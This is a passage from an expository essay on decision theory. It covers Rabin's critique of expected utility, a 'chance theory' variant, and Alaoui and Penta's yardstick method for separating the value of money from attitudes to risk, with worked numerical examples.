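The economist Matthew Rabin raised another problem for expected utility. Many people would refuse a coin flip that wins them $11 or loses them $10, however rich they were. Rabin showed that an expected-utility maximiser who refused it at every level of wealth would also refuse to risk $100 on a coin flip, however much she could win. Her utility curve would have to bend a little over every small stretch of wealth, and the bends add up. Lena also refuses the small bet, because the worst result leaves her 10 worse off, and an even chance of ending up $21 above that result is worth only 0.5 × 0.8 × 21 = 8.4 to her. But she will risk $100 on a coin flip if she can win more than $150.

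Chance theory's condition on slopes implies that a person always prefers the average payoff of a gamble to the gamble itself, so she never buys a lottery ticket that costs more than it pays on average. When both options in both pairs are gambles that might pay nothing, she uses only u and satisfies independence, so she can't reverse her choice as people do in some experiments. If there is no limit to the sums involved, v can't flatten out as Bernoulli's logarithm does, because it must stay steeper than u at every sum. This limits how far the theory can separate the worth of wealth from attitudes to risk. Chance theory agrees with expected utility only about people who value gambles at their average payoff, so it isn't a generalisation of expected utility.

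A sure €100 is worth 100 to Lena, but if there is a one-in-a-million chance that she gets nothing instead, the lottery is worth just under 80 to her, because her worst prize is now nothing. She would therefore give up about €20 to remove a risk she might not otherwise notice. Schmidt and Zank see a related problem in the fact that a meteorite could always strike. If immediate death is the worst prize of every lottery, the theory more or less turns into expected utility. They suggest that people ignore very unlikely events, or that the worst prize should count only when its probability passes some threshold. Anyone who applies the theory then has to choose the threshold.

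The theory makes a testable prediction about saving. If someone's income next year is uncertain, the term that contains u does not depend on how much she saves, so only her lowest possible income affects her choice. Making her bonus riskier should not change her savings, but cutting her guaranteed salary should make her save more if v flattens as wealth grows.

### A yardstick for the value of money

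Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta keep expected utility and look for two functions within it. They start from the common view, quoted from Menahem Yaari, that expected utility leaves attitudes to risk and to wealth "forever bonded together". *Foundations of Risk Aversion* (2016) had already tried to separate these attitudes by measuring risk aversion on a scale other than money. Alaoui and Penta's *What's in a u?* (2025) uses a second good as the scale.

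Call the amount of money m and the amount of the second good, the **yardstick**, y. The argument has three steps.

In the first step, the person ranks sure bundles of money and yardstick by f(m) + y. If she would give up 6 units of yardstick for her first €50 and 4 for her next €50, then f rises by 6 and then by 4. So f is a riskless utility derived from trades instead of introspection.

Next, suppose her preferences among lotteries over such bundles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. She then has a utility function on bundles that ranks sure bundles in the same order as f(m) + y. So it has the form g(f(m) + y), where g is increasing but could so far have any shape.

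The last step adds **yardstick neutrality**, the condition that her preferences among money lotteries do not depend on how much yardstick she has. If we give her t more units, she evaluates the same lotteries with g(x + t) in place of g(x), where x stands for f(m). Both functions represent the same preferences, so they can differ only in their zero and their unit:

g(x + t) = a · g(x) + b,

where a and b may depend on t but not on x. Differentiating once gives g′(x + t) = a · g′(x), and differentiating again gives g″(x + t) = a · g″(x). Dividing one by the other, we find that the bend of g is the same at x + t as at x. Since t can be any number, the bend is a constant, which Alaoui and Penta call α. So g is either a straight line, when α = 0, or

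g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α.

Economists say that such a function has constant absolute risk aversion. With no yardstick in hand, the utility of money is u(m) = g(f(m)), and its bend is

r_u(m) = r_f(m) + α · f′(m).

This is Dyer and Sarin's equation with a constant relative risk attitude. Bell and Raiffa thought rationality required the attitude to be constant, and Alaoui and Penta derive its constancy from neutrality.

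Bernoulli's logarithm gives the simplest case. If f(m) = ln m, then f′(m) = 1/m and r_f(m) = 1/m, so

r_u(m) = 1/m + α/m = (1 + α)/m.

Multiplying by m gives relative risk aversion, the usual measure of caution about gambles that stake a given share of one's wealth. Here it is 1 + α at every level of wealth. Bernoulli's player has 100 ducats and stakes 50 on a fair game. If α = 0, she values playing the same as having 86.6 ducats for sure, as Bernoulli calculated. If α = 1, her utility is 1 − 1/m and the sure amount is 75 ducats. If α = −1, her liking for risk exactly offsets the falling value of each extra ducat, and the sure amount is 100.

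A positive α also removes the indifference that Savage found preposterous, between a sure $1 million and a coin flip for $10,000 or $100 million. If someone values money logarithmically and α = 1, the coin flip is only as good as about $20,000 for certain.

Alaoui and Penta's main example is a firm that cares only about profit. It measures value in its own currency, so f(m) = m. In their framework the firm can still have any α, so it need not be risk-neutral. Economists usually infer that it must be, and then have trouble explaining why firms buy insurance. With α = 0.01 for profits in millions of euros, the firm values an even chance of €100 million or nothing at about €38 million. The framework's Neutrality condition implies that it would apply the same discount however large its other profits were.

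Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, derives a constant of the same kind from different assumptions and applies the idea to the welfare of groups. In this account, utility combines a person's welfare with their attitude to risks in welfare. Harsanyi's theorem then assumes that society is neutral to such risks even if its members are not. Dietrich proposes that society instead adopt the average attitude of its members.

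### What neutrality assumes

Expected utility has always allowed a prize's worth to differ from its utility, as it does for Emil. Alaoui and Penta add a restriction on g, which comes from neutrality, and a way of finding f from choices. Emil does not satisfy the restriction if we measure worth in yardstick. He prefers €50, with a worth of 0.36, to an even chance of a worth of 0 or 1, because √0.36 = 0.6 is more than 0.5. If he gets one more unit of yardstick whichever option he chooses, he compares √1.36, which is about 1.17, with the average of √1 and √2, which is about 1.21, and takes the gamble. An exponential g with α at about 2.06 would reproduce his three utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 without this reversal.

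Emil may be reasonable. If f(m) + y is a person's whole welfare, neutrality requires her to be as willing to risk a unit of welfare when badly off as when well off. Many people would expect someone with little welfare to be more careful with it. Alaoui and Penta treat neutrality as part of what makes a good a yardstick, so a good that changes a person's attitude to gambles doesn't qualify. They compare neutrality with state independence, which Savage needed to separate probability from utility. The comparison is apt, but neutrality is easier to test, because an experimenter can offer the same money gambles to someone with a little of a good and then with a lot of it.

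Passing the test does not settle which good is the right yardstick. Suppose Nina's utility for a bundle of m thousand euros, a units of tea and b units of honey is

b − e^(−a)/m.

With honey held fixed, Nina ranks sure bundles of money and tea by ln m + a. Extra tea multiplies the utility of every money prize by the same factor, so it never changes her choice between money lotteries. Tea is therefore an acceptable yardstick, with f(m) = ln m and α = 1. With tea held at zero, she ranks bundles of money and honey by b − 1/m, and extra honey adds the same amount to the utility of every money prize. Honey is acceptable too, but with f(m) = −1/m and α = 0. With tea as the yardstick, Nina dislikes risk itself, whereas with honey her caution comes entirely from the falling worth of extra money.

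Alaoui and Penta argue that f has the same shape for every good that passes their tests. Their proof assumes that each good leaves the trade-offs among the others unchanged, so that tea and honey would exchange at a constant rate. Nina's tea and honey do not, because the more tea she has, the less honey she will give for another unit. An experimenter who varied all three goods together would reject the tea and keep the honey, but adding a fourth good might lead him to reject the honey in the same way. We therefore know the shape of f only relative to the goods in the test, unless we have another reason to think one of them measures welfare.

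### Finding the two functions in data

Choices among money lotteries cannot separate f from g. Bernoulli's player values her game at 75 ducats if f(m) = ln m and α = 1, and also if f(m) = −1/m and α = 0. To prove that the yardstick leaves the possible utility functions for money unchanged, Alaoui and Penta set α at 0 and let f alone determine the utility function. Lotteries do give partial information if we are willing to extend the person's utility function to every sum. An exponential g is bounded on one side, so a utility function that is unbounded in both directions, as the logarithm is, requires α = 0.

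To find f, an experimenter needs to observe riskless choices that involve another good. Alaoui and Penta suggest an artificial good, the share of a large group of anonymous strangers who each receive a token. The person decides how much money she would give up to increase that share, with no chance involved. This works only if each additional stranger matters as much to her as the last. Once f is known, the experimenter can infer α from her choices between money gambles.

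Even then, the size of α depends on the units. If we halve the yardstick's unit, f doubles and α halves, but the sign of α and the shape of f stay the same. The result of 1 + α for the logarithm holds only if a unit of the yardstick is worth a rise of 1 in ln m, which means multiplying the person's money by about 2.7. To compare two people's α, we must assume that a unit of the yardstick is worth the same to both.

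An analyst without a yardstick could assume a formula for f. Alaoui and Penta consider a power function with a constant relative risk aversion of γ, which gives

r_u(m) = α · m^(−γ) + γ/m.

In principle, the analyst can measure r_u at several sums and find the α and γ that fit best. But r_u is 2/m both when γ = 1 and α = 1 and when γ = 2 and α = 0. So with Bernoulli's logarithm (γ = 1), the data cannot distinguish a dislike of risk from a faster fall in the worth of extra money. For other values of γ the analyst can separate the two, but only because he has assumed the formula.

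Lotteries over dates are more promising. Suppose a prize is worth 1 today and loses a tenth of its worth with each year of delay. A person can have it for certain in two years, when it is worth 0.81, or flip a coin to get it in one year or three. The coin flip has an average worth of (0.9 + 0.729)/2 = 0.8145. Under the standard theory she must prefer the coin flip, but experiments suggest that many people don't. With α = 2 she values the coin flip at 0.807, so she takes the certain date. An experimenter could use riskless choices between dates to find the worth of the prize at each date, and then use the coin flip to find α.

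This method measures a prize's worth at one date against its worth at another, and it assumes that worths at different dates add up. In the Sydney experiment, the shape of the riskless curve changed with the formula for combining the dates, so α would change too.

The framework may explain why people are cautious in one part of life and bold in another. Alaoui and Penta describe a Formula 1 driver who buys insurance and spreads his investments but takes great risks on the track. If he is so rich that each extra dollar is worth as much to him as the last, his caution with money must come from a positive α. His risk-taking on the track must then come from an f for racing success that steepens sharply, so that going from a good season to a great one matters more to him than going from a poor season to a good one. This explanation follows Dyer and Sarin's conjecture that a person has a single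 attitude to risk for every attribute. An experimenter could test the conjecture by measuring how the driver trades money against racing success when no risk is involved, then using those trade-offs to predict his gambles.
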